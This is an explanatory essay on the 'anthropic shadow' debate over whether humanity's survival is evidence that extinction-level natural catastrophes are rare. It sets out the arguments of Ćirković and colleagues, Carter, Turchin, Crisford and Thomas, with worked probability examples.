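# Judging Extinction Risk from the Fact That We Survived

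## Events that would leave no one to record them

Researchers often start estimating the risk of human extinction by counting craters and dating layers of volcanic ash to work out how often large impacts and eruptions have happened. But they could never find an event that ended all life on Earth, because it would have cut off the line of descent that led to humans. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what to conclude from the absence of such events in the record. Some hold that it is evidence that they are rare. Others hold that people would have found none however common they were, and so can learn little or nothing from the absence.

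An early version of this argument dates from 1686, when the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle asked why comets travel in planes steeply tilted to those of the planets. He answered that comets moving in the planets' own plane would strike the Earth so often that its inhabitants would not have survived to ask about them. *On the First Anthropic Argument in Astrobiology* (Ćirković 2003) drew attention to this neglected argument. Fontenelle wanted to explain a feature of the solar system, whereas the modern dispute is about how much danger the Earth has been in.

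About 74,000 years ago, the volcano Toba erupted on Sumatra. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, cautiously mentions a speculative account in which only about a thousand people survived. Geologists can study Toba because some people did survive. They have found no trace of an eruption large enough to sterilize the planet, and they could not have, because if one had happened at any point in the history of life, there would be no geologists to find it.

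Such an eruption would be an omnicidal event, meaning one that permanently ends all life, or all observers, on a planet. An event that sterilized the young Earth would not count if life had then started again, because there could still be observers to find evidence of it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) used the title phrase for past events that people could not find because those events would have kept people from existing. They argued that estimates based on past frequencies are therefore too low.

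*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the possible causes, points out that human extinction would take something either very improbable by historical standards or unprecedented. This leaves little other evidence for judging the risk, so if the long survival of life is usable evidence, it is some of the best available.

### Whether it happened, and how likely it was

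Three questions about the sterilizing eruption are easily confused: whether it happened, how probable it was, and how probable it is in future.

Everyone in the dispute agrees that no eruption has wiped out humanity. It is much harder to tell how probable one was, because a planet where such eruptions almost never occur and a planet that has been extremely lucky can have identical records. Similarly, someone who flips a bent coin once and gets tails knows that it did not land heads, but not whether the chance of heads was one in a hundred or one in two.

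Estimating the future chance of extinction from the past chance requires assuming that conditions have stayed roughly the same. That is reasonable enough for volcanoes and asteroids, but not for dangers that people have recently created. *Homo sapiens* has existed for some 200,000 years, and nuclear weapons for about eighty of them. For this reason, *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) excludes nuclear weapons and climate change from its estimate and covers only natural hazards that earlier humans also faced, for which the record runs to many thousands or even millions of years.

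Most of the argument is about how likely a catastrophe was in the past. The puzzle is compelling because past and future differ in what people can find. Ćirković observes in the 2007 paper that a person can expect a huge catastrophe tomorrow, but cannot expect to find traces of one yesterday that would have prevented that person's existence. This is true even if the eruption was exactly as likely yesterday as it is tomorrow.

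### Evidence about what nobody could see

Nobody on Earth could ever confirm the claim "A sterilizing eruption has happened here", but our existence is conclusive evidence against it. Similarly, no one has ever noticed being in a dreamless sleep, but anyone who is awake has excellent grounds for denying that they are in one.

Nobody can support the claim that sterilizing eruptions were *likely* by digging one up, but evidence can still bear on it, because a claim about chances also makes other things more or less probable. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) considers the hypothesis that intelligent life is so improbable that it would most likely have arisen nowhere in the cosmos. No observer could confirm this by seeing a cosmos without observers. Yet Bostrom accepts that the existence of intelligent life on Earth counts against it, since under that hypothesis there would probably have been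 no observations at all. This concession is notable because he later co-wrote two of the main papers warning against inferring safety from survival. But he adds that if intelligent life would have arisen *somewhere* under both of two rival hypotheses, its presence on Earth does not help to choose between them.

The prior is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. In everyday English "likelihood" means any probability, but here it means the probability of the evidence, not of the hypothesis. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) gives Bayes's theorem in its shortest form, that the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood. Evidence therefore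 favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. If two hypotheses made it equally probable, their relative probabilities stay the same.

A selection effect arises when a way of collecting data can pick up only part of what is there. An *observation selection effect* is a limit on what evidence can be found, set by the conditions needed for someone to be there to find it. A sterilizing eruption, for example, would leave no one to record it. Bostrom contrasts this kind of effect with a story from Francis Bacon about a temple that displayed pictures of sailors who had made vows to the gods and then escaped shipwreck. A sceptic asked where the pictures were of those who had made their vows and drowned. In *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, a web version of his opening chapter, Bostrom calls this a selection effect but not an observational one, because people on shore could have noticed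 that sailors were missing.

### Nets and centenarians

Bostrom's first example, borrowed from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, is a fishing net. Someone catches a hundred fish, all more than six inches long. This is strong evidence that the pond holds few small fish if the net catches fish of every size equally well, but no evidence of that if small fish slip through the mesh.

Suppose that either half the fish in a large pond are small or none are. With a fine net, a random catch of ten fish would be all large with probability (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024, if half the fish are small, and with certainty if none are. Catching ten large fish would therefore be strong evidence that the pond has no small ones. With a net that every small fish escapes, any catch is all large in both cases, so it provides no evidence about whether the pond has small fish.

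The Earth's record looks a lot like the catch from the wide-holed net. The philosopher Teruji Thomas suspects that this resemblance is the main reason people distrust the record, and his *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) aims to show how the resemblance can mislead. His angler, Sarah, knows that her net has six-inch holes and that she has caught only large fish. Given the holes, she learns nothing more about the fish in the pond from her catch. Normally she can't infer anything about them from the holes either, because the size of a net's holes has no connection with the fish in this particular pond.

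Thomas then supposes that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and that Sarah knows this. The wide holes are now good evidence that the pond contains no small fish, even though, as before, she could not have caught one. The conclusion also depends on what she knows. If she doesn't know how wide the holes are, a catch of large fish gives her some evidence against small ones, even if any small fish were certain to escape.

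He makes the same point with a medical example. A researcher, David, seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack in a hundred years. This tells him next to nothing about the diet, because he went looking for people aged a hundred and would presumably have found some even if the diet were rather bad for the heart. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all ten had lived to a hundred, that would be good evidence for the diet. Both groups consist entirely of centenarians, but only the second was chosen without regard to how long its members would live.

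Thomas concludes that the impossibility of having had different evidence "is not important in itself". That seems right for these cases. A filter makes evidence worthless when the filter would have been there whichever hypothesis is true, but its presence is informative when one hypothesis makes it more probable. For the eruption, the filter is the fact that there are people on Earth now. Given that fact, the absence of a sterilizing eruption adds no further evidence. The remaining question is whether the presence of people is itself evidence. The net examples can't settle this, because Sarah would have existed whatever was in the pond. Thomas admits that neither of his centenarian studies exactly matches the position of someone whose own existence depended on the outcome.

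### The two-period example

A model in which the observer's existence does depend on the outcome can be very simple. The one used from here on comes from trammell, a commenter on *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024), a forum post that introduced Thomas's paper to a wider audience.

In a simple model, one planet lasts at most two periods, with one observer alive in each. The planet is either dangerous or safe, with a prior probability of 1/2 for each. At the end of period one, a supervolcano may wipe out life. Life has a 1/2 chance of surviving to period two if the planet is dangerous and a 9/10 chance if it is safe. If someone finds that they are alive in period two, how probable should they think it is that their planet is dangerous?

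There are four possible histories:

| History | Probability at the outset | Is anyone alive in period two? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous planet, life ends | 1/4 | No |
| Dangerous planet, life survives | 1/4 | Yes |
| Safe planet, life ends | 1/20 | No |
| Safe planet, life survives | 9/20 | Yes |

The plain Bayesian answer is to strike out the two histories in which life ends and compare what is left. The surviving histories had a combined probability of 1/4 + 9/20 = 7/10, of which the dangerous planet accounts for 1/4:

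$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{alive in period two}) = \frac{1/4}{7/10} = \frac{5}{14} \approx 0.36$$

So the probability that the planet is dangerous falls from 1/2 to 5/14, and the probability that it is safe rises to 9/14. The estimated chance that period one would end in extinction, averaged over the two kinds of planet, drops from 30% to about 24%. It stays above zero even though the observer is certain that no extinction took place.

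This shift is modest because even the dangerous planet had a 50% chance of surviving the period. But each survival multiplies the odds that the planet is dangerous by 5/9, so someone who counted ten survivals in the same way would put the probability of the dangerous planet at about 0.3%. The history of life on Earth is much longer than ten periods, so it matters a lot whether the calculation is legitimate. The example stops at two periods because Trammell wanted to keep out the separate problem of what people should infer from the possibility that others will live after them.

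The likelihoods are open to dispute. The figures 1/2 and 9/10 are the chances that life reaches period two, calculated without assuming that it does. If one assumes from the start that there is an observer in period two, that observer was certain to find a past without extinction on either kind of planet. Both likelihoods are then 1, and the posterior stays at 1/2. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), which discusses the same problem in connection with quantum mechanics, describes the choice as one between treating the existence of life as evidence and conditioning on it from the beginning.

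Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, object to 5/14 on the grounds that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. In this example, that reasoning would leave the probability of danger at 1/2. Thomas, who treats survival as ordinary evidence, would accept 5/14. The self-sampling assumption, on which people should reason as if they were randomly picked from all the observers of some suitable kind in the actual world, also yields 5/14, by trammell's calculation. So does the self-indication assumption, on which a person's existence favours hypotheses with more observers, though it starts from a probability of danger slightly below 1/2 (15/34) before the observer learns which period it is. Full non-indexical conditioning, a later rule under which people condition on the fact that someone with exactly their memories exists, also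 gives 5/14, because the tiny chance of a period-two observer having those exact memories is the same on both planets and cancels out.

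## The case that survival says nothing about deadly risks

Someone alive in period two of the example can keep the probability of danger at 1/2 only by not counting their survival as evidence. Brandon Carter, the astrophysicist who introduced the term "anthropic principle" in 1974, gave a classic argument for not counting it in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). He begins with a case much like the fishing net. A barn is losing wheat, and either mice or rats could be mainly responsible. Someone sets an ordinary mousetrap, and the first animal it catches is a mouse. But such a trap hardly ever catches a rat, so unless mice were very scarce, the first catch would be a mouse whichever animal was mainly responsible.

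Carter then asks whether life is common or rare on habitable planets. If astronomers found life on a second planet, picked at random, that would be evidence that life is common. But Earth is the only planet known to have life, and it had to have life for anyone to ask the question. Carter concludes that life on Earth has "no discriminating power at all" between the two hypotheses. He notes that the biologist Francis Crick made the same point in 1981 and suggested calling it "the statistical fallacy" to infer from life on Earth that life is common.

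Carter's rule is that the likelihoods in Bayes's theorem must allow for whatever had to be true for anyone to make the observation. Experimenters routinely allow for the limits of their instruments, and he wants theorists to allow for being living organisms. In the two-period example, following this rule keeps the answer at 1/2.

Carter thought we can learn something from when we came to exist, though not from the bare fact that we exist. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilization, and the Sun's stable lifetime is about 10 billion. These numbers are surprisingly close for two unrelated processes. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, it should have appeared much earlier. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, the few planets that produce it would tend to do so after much of the available time has passed. Carter therefore inferred that civilizations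 are very rare.

He also acknowledged that there is "no absolute distinction" between facts we assume at the start and facts we count as evidence. He had in mind a dispute about whether gravity weakens over time. Moving a fact about our form of life from one category to the other made no difference there, because both theories made it equally probable. In the eruption example, however, survival is more probable on a safe planet than on a dangerous one, so the choice determines whether the answer is 1/2 or 5/14.

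### A single catastrophe

In a 2007 paper, Ćirković applied this reasoning to the survival of life. He was answering supporters of the "rare Earth" hypothesis, who think that complex life is exceptional in the galaxy. They argue that the Earth's catastrophes were mild enough to spare life but severe enough to clear away dominant species and make room for new ones. The object that struck at the end of the age of dinosaurs was between 10 and 20 kilometres across, and Ćirković agrees that a much smaller or much larger one would probably have left no humans today. But he argues that observers anywhere would have to find a history that allowed them to exist, so the Earth's record cannot show whether its history was unusual.

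To show the effect on estimates of risk, he built a model with one possible catastrophe, such as an eruption on the scale of Toba, in a fixed stretch of the past. The event chance P is the probability that the eruption occurs, and the survival chance Q is the probability that humans survive it if it does. Ćirković and colleagues used the same model in 2010. It has three possible histories:

| History | Probability at the outset | Are there people now? |
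|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 1 − P | Yes |
| Eruption, humans survive | PQ | Yes |
| Eruption, humans die out | P(1 − Q) | No |

People can find themselves only in one of the top two rows, which have a combined probability of 1 − P + PQ. The eruption happened in only one of those rows, with probability PQ. Dividing gives the probability that it happened, given that we exist:

$$P(\text{eruption} \mid \text{we exist}) = \frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}$$

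Both papers use an example in which an eruption of this size has a 50% chance of happening in a million years (P = 0.5) and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1). Then PQ is 0.05 and 1 − P + PQ is 0.55, so the probability that the eruption happened, given that humans survived, is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11.

Geologists might underestimate the chance of a deadly eruption if they judge it only from their own planet's record. Suppose each of 1,000 planets has a 1/2 chance of an eruption, and people have a 1/10 chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have no eruption, and people survive on about 50 of the other 500. Geologists can therefore find ash on only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets. If those on each planet estimated the chance of an eruption from their own record, their estimates would average 1/11, well below the true chance of 1/2.

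The papers measure the error with an *overconfidence parameter*, η, which is the true chance of the event divided by the probability that it happened given that we exist:

$$\eta = \frac{P}{PQ/(1 - P + PQ)} = \frac{1 - P + PQ}{Q}$$

In the example, η is 0.55/0.1, or 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues take this to mean that the eruption is 5.5 times as probable as people would infer from the record.

The formula is equivalent to 1 + (1 − P)(1 − Q)/Q. The parameter η never drops below 1, so in this model an estimate based on the record never overstates the danger. It equals 1 only if the catastrophe was certain to happen or certain to be survivable. For a given survival chance, the error is largest for rare events. With Q at 0.1, lowering P from 0.5 to 0.01 raises η from 5.5 to 9.9.

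The survival chance can have a far larger effect, because Q is in the denominator. With P held at 0.5:

| Survival chance Q | Probability that the event happened, given that we exist | Overconfidence η |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| 1/10 | 1/11 | 5.5 |
| 1/100 | 1/101 | 50.5 |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,001 | 500.5 |

As Q approaches zero, the numerator (1 − P + PQ) approaches 1 − P, which is 1/2 here, while the denominator approaches zero. The parameter therefore grows without limit for any event that was not certain to happen.

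### Events that are certain to kill

If Q is exactly zero, no inhabited planet has such an event in its past, whatever P is. Q is zero for the supervolcano in the two-period example, so anyone alive in period two finds no trace of an eruption, even though one was five times as likely on the dangerous planet as on the safe one. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe them out.

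They claim only that the record would look the same if such events were frequent, not that the events are frequent. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* had already taken this argument to an extreme. Tegmark and Bostrom wrote there that our being alive does not seem to rule out that a typical region of space is sterilized every 10,000 years, and that the Earth has just been very lucky. Over 4 billion years, the Earth would have had to be lucky about 400,000 times in a row. The shorter version they published in *Nature*, which Thomas quotes, adds the condition that intelligent observers need at least 4.6 billion years to arise. This makes the claim easier to defend, because every observer would then see a history of survival at least that long, however dangerous the universe was.

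People who accept this can still estimate the risk from other evidence. The 2010 paper gives the example of a black hole passing through the solar system. Even someone who knew the Earth's entire history could not estimate the chance of this from the fact that no black hole has destroyed the planet. But astronomers know roughly what kinds of objects are in our part of the Milky Way, which they did not learn from the Earth's survival, so an estimate based on that knowledge is almost free of the bias. Tegmark and Bostrom also used evidence other than survival, and calculated a limit on the danger from the ages of planets and how late the Earth formed.

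### Many chances of disaster

A single eruption is a very simple history, so Ćirković and colleagues also sketched a model with N separate chances of a disaster. Each time, a disaster occurs with probability α, and each disaster kills all observers with probability β. These take the place of P and 1 − Q in the simpler model. The probability that k disasters occur and observers survive all of them is

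$$P(k, \text{observers} \mid \alpha, \beta) = \binom{N}{k}\,\alpha^k (1-\alpha)^{N-k} (1-\beta)^k$$

The first part is the usual formula for getting k heads in N flips of a biased coin, and the last factor is the probability of living through all k disasters. If every combination of α and β is equally likely at the start, averaging over them gives 1/((1 + k)(1 + N)). Dividing by this number gives the posterior for α and β. (The paper's printed formula multiplies by it, which is a slip.)

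If observers find no disasters in their past, they learn nothing about β, the lethality of disasters. If they find two, the posterior for β is proportional to (1 − β)², which lowers the average estimate of lethality from 1/2 to 1/4. So people who have survived several known catastrophes do have evidence that such catastrophes are not usually fatal.

Adding up the formula over every possible k gives the probability that any observers are left, which simplifies to (1 − αβ)<sup>N</sup>. The paper suggests thinking of this as the density of observers across a large collection of Earth-like planets. The density falls as disasters become more common or more deadly.

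The figures from the Toba example show how misleading a quiet past could be. Suppose 10,000 planets each go through four periods, with a 50% chance of a disaster in each period (α = 0.5) and a 90% chance that a disaster kills all observers (β = 0.9). About 915 planets still have observers at the end, and 625 of those have never had a disaster. So about 68% of the inhabited planets have a clean record, compared with 6% of the original 10,000. Observers on those 625 planets could feel quite safe, yet they would face a 45% chance of extinction in the next period. Ćirković and colleagues proposed simulating large numbers of worlds in this way and expected the survivors' values to be "strongly biased".

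### The censored region

Real catastrophes vary in size, and life can recover from many of them given enough time. Ćirković and colleagues therefore plot the Earth's past on a plane, with time along one axis and severity along the other. Events below a sloping boundary are compatible with there being observers today, and geologists can hope to find traces of them. The region above the boundary is the anthropic shadow, a censored region from which the record contains no samples.

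The boundary slopes because an early disaster leaves more time for recovery. Early in the planet's history, collisions with bodies hundreds of kilometres across may have repeatedly melted the whole crust, and observers still evolved billions of years later. A similar collision a million years ago would have ruled them out. The boundary can also exclude events that stop well short of sterilizing the planet. The 2010 paper considers the half-joking suggestion that some dinosaurs might have become intelligent. It dates the impact that finished off the dinosaurs to 65 million years ago. That impact probably left the Earth unsuitable for the evolution of observers 63 million years ago, but evidently did not prevent them from evolving by about a million years ago.

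The paper's main example is an object 100 kilometres across. Nobody could ever find evidence that one hit the Earth in the last million years, or at any time since abundant animal fossils first appeared about 545 million years ago, because the impact would have prevented us from existing. Extending a smooth curve from the known impacts to that size would therefore underestimate how often such objects hit. The paper reports a possible sign of the shadow's boundary in the sizes and ages of known craters. It treats the shadow as a problem in addition to erosion, which removes old evidence whether or not the impact would have prevented anyone from existing.

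Another selection effect could work in the opposite direction. Ćirković pointed out in a 2007 footnote that if mass extinctions helped make room for intelligent life, observers will always find enough of them in their past, even if catastrophes are typically much rarer than the Earth's record suggests. The record could then overstate how common moderate disasters are and understate how common the worst ones are. Neither of the toy models includes this effect, which is one reason to be careful about treating η as a correction for real hazards.

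### Where the bias should appear, and why it might matter

Ćirković and colleagues expect the bias in hazards that meet three conditions:

- The hazard could have destroyed our species or its ancestors.
- Its frequency is still uncertain enough for the record to matter.
- Estimates of that frequency come largely from evidence on the Earth.

The paper lists asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extremely strong solar flares, though these meet the conditions to different degrees. Supervolcanoes perhaps meet them best, since almost all the evidence for them is in the Earth's own rocks. Astronomers can count stellar explosions in other galaxies, and those counts do not depend on our survival. Impacts fall in between. As the paper acknowledges, telescope surveys now matter more than craters for judging the danger from asteroids. The Moon also has a better impact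 record than the Earth, but scientists could not yet date enough of its craters precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusual early period of heavy bombardment.

The authors worry that governments and scientists may be devoting too little effort to dangers that seem rarer than they are. They think better estimates would lead to better decisions about prevention. They were particularly worried about safety arguments for particle colliders. Piet Hut and Martin Rees, for example, found reassurance in the fact that the Earth and Moon have survived natural collisions of much higher energy. On this view, that survival offers no reassurance if the feared disaster would have left no observers.

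The paper recommends greater caution but does not give a corrected rate for any actual hazard. According to the paper, accurate corrections would need more realistic models, except where Q is zero. Its call for caution also has little direct bearing on most human-made dangers, because deep history contains hardly any information about them for a selection effect to distort.

### Who has used the argument since

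Many discussions of extinction risk now mention the anthropic shadow, but some people associated with the idea accept only part of it. One is Toby Ord, who co-wrote the 2019 estimate of the natural extinction rate. Thomas cites Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) as stating that the shadow leads to a form of survivorship bias. Yet in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview about the book, Ord said of the risk from supervolcanoes that "we know it to be low from our survival". He estimated the risk at about one in 10,000 per century, based partly on humanity having already lasted 2,000 centuries.

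Ord was more explicit in another interview, Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021). He accepted that observation selection effects exist and could hide some dangers. But he also said that the length of time we have survived is "some kind of evidence", because long survival is less probable in a world where deadly events are common. He added that humanity's record is not just a selection effect, since other species typically last about 10,000 centuries.

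In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) takes the argument much further than the 2010 paper did. He imagines that the Earth's core contains a natural nuclear reactor with a 50% chance of exploding and sterilizing the surface in any 100 million years. The planet's chance of lasting 4.5 billion years would be 1 in 2<sup>45</sup>, or about 1 in 35 trillion. Any inhabitants alive after that time would still have an even chance of lasting another 100 million years. Turchin concludes that even a bias this large should not make natural disasters an urgent worry.

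He does worry that people might set off a disaster that is long overdue. Some dangers build up like pressure in a balloon, and if one has somehow gone unreleased for too long, a small disturbance will set it off. He calls this *anthropic fragility*. It requires a danger that grows as some quantity accumulates, an unknown threshold, and human actions that push the quantity towards that threshold. Asteroids do not qualify, because apart from deflecting them, people can do almost nothing to change the chance of an impact.

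Turchin applies this argument mainly to the climate. He quotes a 2013 paper in which climate scientists argued that the Earth was very warm about 100 million years ago and life flourished, so temperatures then cannot have been high enough to trigger a runaway "moist greenhouse". He objects that if one had been triggered, nobody would be around to consult the record. He wants urgent research into ways of cooling the planet quickly, in case human-caused warming crosses an unknown threshold.

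If the record cannot distinguish a stable climate from a fragile one that has lasted by luck, it gives no reason to think that ours is fragile. Yet Turchin asserts that we are *more likely* to live in a world where a catastrophe is overdue, so he needs independent grounds for thinking that such worlds are common. He offers some, including computer models of Earth-like planets in which chance played a significant part in whether they stayed habitable. His claim has to rest mostly on those models and the physics of the greenhouse effect. Even then, as he admits, the argument cannot identify which quantity is close to its threshold, or how close.

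The reasoning also still appears in work on life elsewhere. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, a preprint from November, Spahn and Teufl (2026) model the probability that Earth would have received a signal from another civilization by now. This probability depends on how often life on a planet dies out before it becomes intelligent. Echoing Carter, they write that life's success on Earth does not allow "any meaningful deductions" about how probable that success was.

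But a few lines later Spahn and Teufl note that life came through several global catastrophes and "proved rather resilient", and in their example they set the extinction probability at each stage to only 0.1. This looks like a contradiction, though the many-event model offers a partial defence. Having survived known catastrophes is some evidence of how deadly catastrophes of that kind are, even for someone who doesn't count survival alone as evidence. But it isn't evidence of how often worse ones happen. In their larger set of simulations, they let the extinction probabilities vary from 0 to 1, which fits their original statement better. The choice affects their results considerably. In the example, cutting the extinction probabilities for intelligent and spacefaring life from 0.1 to 0.01 raises their upper limit on the probability of contact from 27% to 100%.

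## The case that survival is ordinary evidence of safety

In the Toba example, geologists on the 1,000 imaginary planets underestimated the chance of an eruption, on average, because most of the planets that had one lost their inhabitants. Toby Crisford accepts this arithmetic, but in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he denies that the geologists should therefore raise their estimates. Thomas defended the same conclusion at greater length in a 2024 working paper for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. Both think people can estimate the chance of a deadly event from its past frequency, much as they would estimate the bias of a coin.

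### A sky that changes colour

Crisford imagines a planet where some catastrophe happens at random. It never kills anyone, but each time it may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. After a million years the sky is still blue, and the inhabitants want to know how often the catastrophe tends to happen.

They could reason as Ćirković and colleagues do. Among many planets with the same rate of catastrophes, those with blue skies will have had fewer catastrophes than average, because each one could have turned the sky green. People under blue skies who estimate the rate by counting their past catastrophes will therefore underestimate it, on average. So it seems that anyone who sees a blue sky should revise that estimate upwards.

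Suppose the inhabitants have counted n catastrophes. The probability that the sky stayed blue through all of them depends on n and on how easily the sky changes colour, but not on how common catastrophes are in general. Once the inhabitants know the count, they learn nothing more about the rate from the sky's colour.

Crisford shows where the tempting argument goes wrong by splitting the probability of the evidence in two ways. Writing λ for the rate of catastrophes,

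$$P(n, \text{blue} \mid \lambda) = P(n \mid \lambda)\,P(\text{blue} \mid n) = P(\text{blue} \mid \lambda)\,P(n \mid \text{blue}, \lambda)$$

In the middle expression, λ appears only in the probability of the count, so the inhabitants can ignore the sky's colour when estimating the rate. The tempting argument relies on the last factor, since a low count is unsurprising given a blue sky, even if the rate is high. But it ignores the second-to-last factor, the probability of a blue sky, which is higher if the rate is low. Because the two expressions are equal, these opposite effects of the sky's colour cancel exactly.

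Anyone who wants to defend the anthropic shadow therefore has to explain why observing a living planet differs from observing a blue sky. The obvious difference is that people could have seen a green sky, but nobody could have observed their own extinction. Thomas designed his argument to isolate that difference.

### From a coin to an Earthling

Thomas extends the eruption model over many generations, with one person alive in each until extinction. Before every generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with chance Q. Jack is the nth person on Earth, where n is large. He knows Q but not P, and he learns from the rocks that eruptions have happened with frequency f. Thomas holds that Jack should become confident that P is close to f. He starts from a case that nobody disputes and changes it a little at a time:

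| Who makes the estimate | What an unlucky outcome could do | Does it affect how many people exist? | Could it have prevented this person's existence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob, with a coin | Nothing | No | No |
| Jacob, with a coin and a dog | Make the dog bark | No | No |
| Jill, on Mars | End life on Earth | Yes | No |
| Jack, on Earth | End life on Earth | Yes | Yes |

Jacob is bored at home and flips a coin n times to find its chance of landing heads. If that chance is p, he gets a fraction f of heads with probability

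$$\binom{n}{fn}\,p^{fn}(1-p)^{n-fn}$$

The probability of the observed flips is highest when the coin's chance of heads, p, equals the fraction of heads observed, f, and the peak narrows as the number of flips, n, grows. If Jacob gets 40% heads in 20 flips, a chance of 0.4 makes the result only 1.5 times as probable as a fair coin does. If he gets 40% heads in 400 flips, the ratio is about 3,100. So enough flips will persuade him that the chance is near 0.4, unless he ruled out such values at the start.

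Thomas then gives Jacob a dog, Gemma, who is normally calm but gets excited by portraits. Whenever the coin lands heads, she barks with a known probability of 1 − q. She stays quiet throughout. Jacob has counted the heads himself, so her silence should not change his estimate of the coin's bias. If there were five heads, and Gemma barks at nine heads in ten, the probability of silence is (1/10)<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 100,000, however biased the coin is. If Jacob had not been watching the coin, her silence would suggest that it had rarely landed heads.

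Jill belongs to a line of Martians who face no danger of extinction. She studies the Earth and learns that it has had eruptions with frequency f, none of them fatal. Her position is like Jacob's, with eruptions in place of heads and extinction in place of barking, except that a fatal eruption would have reduced the number of people who ever live. Some ways of handling self-locating evidence make that difference relevant. But Thomas thinks people should normally match their beliefs to the known chances, though he acknowledges that this premise will be controversial. If he is right, Jill can treat the Earth's history as a long series of coin flips.

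The final change is from Jill to Jack. If there had been a fatal eruption, Jill would have lived to find out about it, but Jack would never have existed. Thomas asks what Jack knows that Jill does not. He supposes that both know how the chances work and what has happened on both planets, including that Jack is the nth Earthling and Jill the nth Martian. Each also knows that they are one of these two people, so Jack has only "I am Jack" left to learn. Whatever the chance of an eruption, their shared knowledge leaves exactly two possibilities, and the natural view is that they are equally likely. If so, learning which one is true cannot favour one value of P over another.

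Thomas argues that Jack, like Jill, needs evidence to know that the Earth survived, even though he would not be there otherwise. Jack cannot tell by pure thought that he is an Earthling. Before considering any evidence, he might just as well have been Jill. He has to find out that he lives on Earth and that life there has lasted n generations, and Jill finds out the same facts about the Earth.

How persuasive this is depends on what counts as evidence. Thomas takes a person's evidence to be what that person knows. A follower of Carter would also consider what had to be true for the person to be there, and so could say that Jill may count the Earth's survival as evidence and Jack may not. But then Jack and Jill should keep disagreeing about how likely the next eruption is, even though they know all the same facts about the Earth and could discuss them by radio. That is odd, though not contradictory.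 The issue was still open in August 2026, when *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* listed as the first objection to its own argument that life's existence may not count as evidence.

### Two guns

Crisford challenges Carter's reasoning with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000, and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If players cannot learn anything from their own survival, the player should still think the two guns are equally likely. But by the ordinary calculation, the player should be 99.9% sure of holding the safer gun.

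Jonas Moss did not share Crisford's intuition and argued in a comment on the post that people who can only see blue skies should assume a blue sky when assigning probabilities. If someone outside the universe asked for a sample world and was given one chosen for its blue sky, that person would see a blue sky however common catastrophes were. Crisford replied that this is very different from our position, especially if there is only one world.

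He then supposed that the player must play a second round. A player who has learned nothing from surviving should be willing to switch guns for a trivial reward. But anyone who switches will fire the dangerous gun once, and so has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, while anyone who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance. An onlooker placing bets would back the player who keeps the gun.

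Moss conceded that it looks incoherent to condition on existence "when learning about the probability, but not when we act", and later withdrew the objection, but remained uncomfortable with the idea that people could have observed their own non-existence. Crisford says the game counts heavily against using Carter's approach to make decisions, which is the main purpose of estimating extinction risk, though it does not prove the approach wrong. He gives the example of two planets in the same solar system, one known to have far more catastrophes than the other. People who evolved on the quieter planet would be unwise to move to the other out of distrust of their own record.

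The post describes one way to defend the anthropic shadow, but this defense requires a very large number of inhabited planets and an unusually narrow reference class.

### What the factor of 5.5 measures

If Crisford and Thomas are right, the 2010 paper's factor of 5.5 cannot be a correction that geologists should apply. Its arithmetic is fine, however. The single-eruption formula also holds for each period of Jack's past that life got through. With a chance p of an eruption and a chance q of surviving one, the probability that such a period included an eruption is

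$$p_0 = \frac{pq}{1 - p + pq}$$

With the 2010 paper's figures of 1/2 for p and 1/10 for q, p<sub>0</sub> is again 1/11. Someone who knew that the chance of an eruption in each period was 1/2 and that life had survived a long history should expect to find eruptions in about one period in eleven.

The formula also works in reverse. Suppose survivors find eruptions with frequency f. To find the chance that would lead survivors to expect exactly that frequency, set p<sub>0</sub> equal to f and solve for p:

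$$f(1 - p + pq) = pq \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = p\,[\,q + (1-q)f\,]$$

Thomas calls the answer f<sub>0</sub>:

$$f_0 = \frac{f}{q + (1 - q)f}$$

If f is 1/11 and q is 1/10, then f<sub>0</sub> is 1/2. Survivors would expect to observe a frequency of 1/11 if the chance were 1/2, but this does not necessarily mean that the chance is 1/2 and the observed frequency is 5.5 times too low.

But that calculation assumes a chance of eruption and works out what survivors would find. A risk analyst has to infer the chance from what people have found, so the analyst must also consider how probable it was that anyone would survive. Life gets through each period with probability 0.55 if the chance of an eruption is 1/2, and about 0.92 if it is 1/11. Over a long history, survival is therefore far more probable if the chance is 1/11.

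Ćirković and colleagues wrote that the "actual probability" of the event is 5.5 times "our initial estimate". Thomas says he cannot tell exactly what they meant. He asks whether the first phrase means the event's chance and the second its observed frequency, and he rejects the claim if so.

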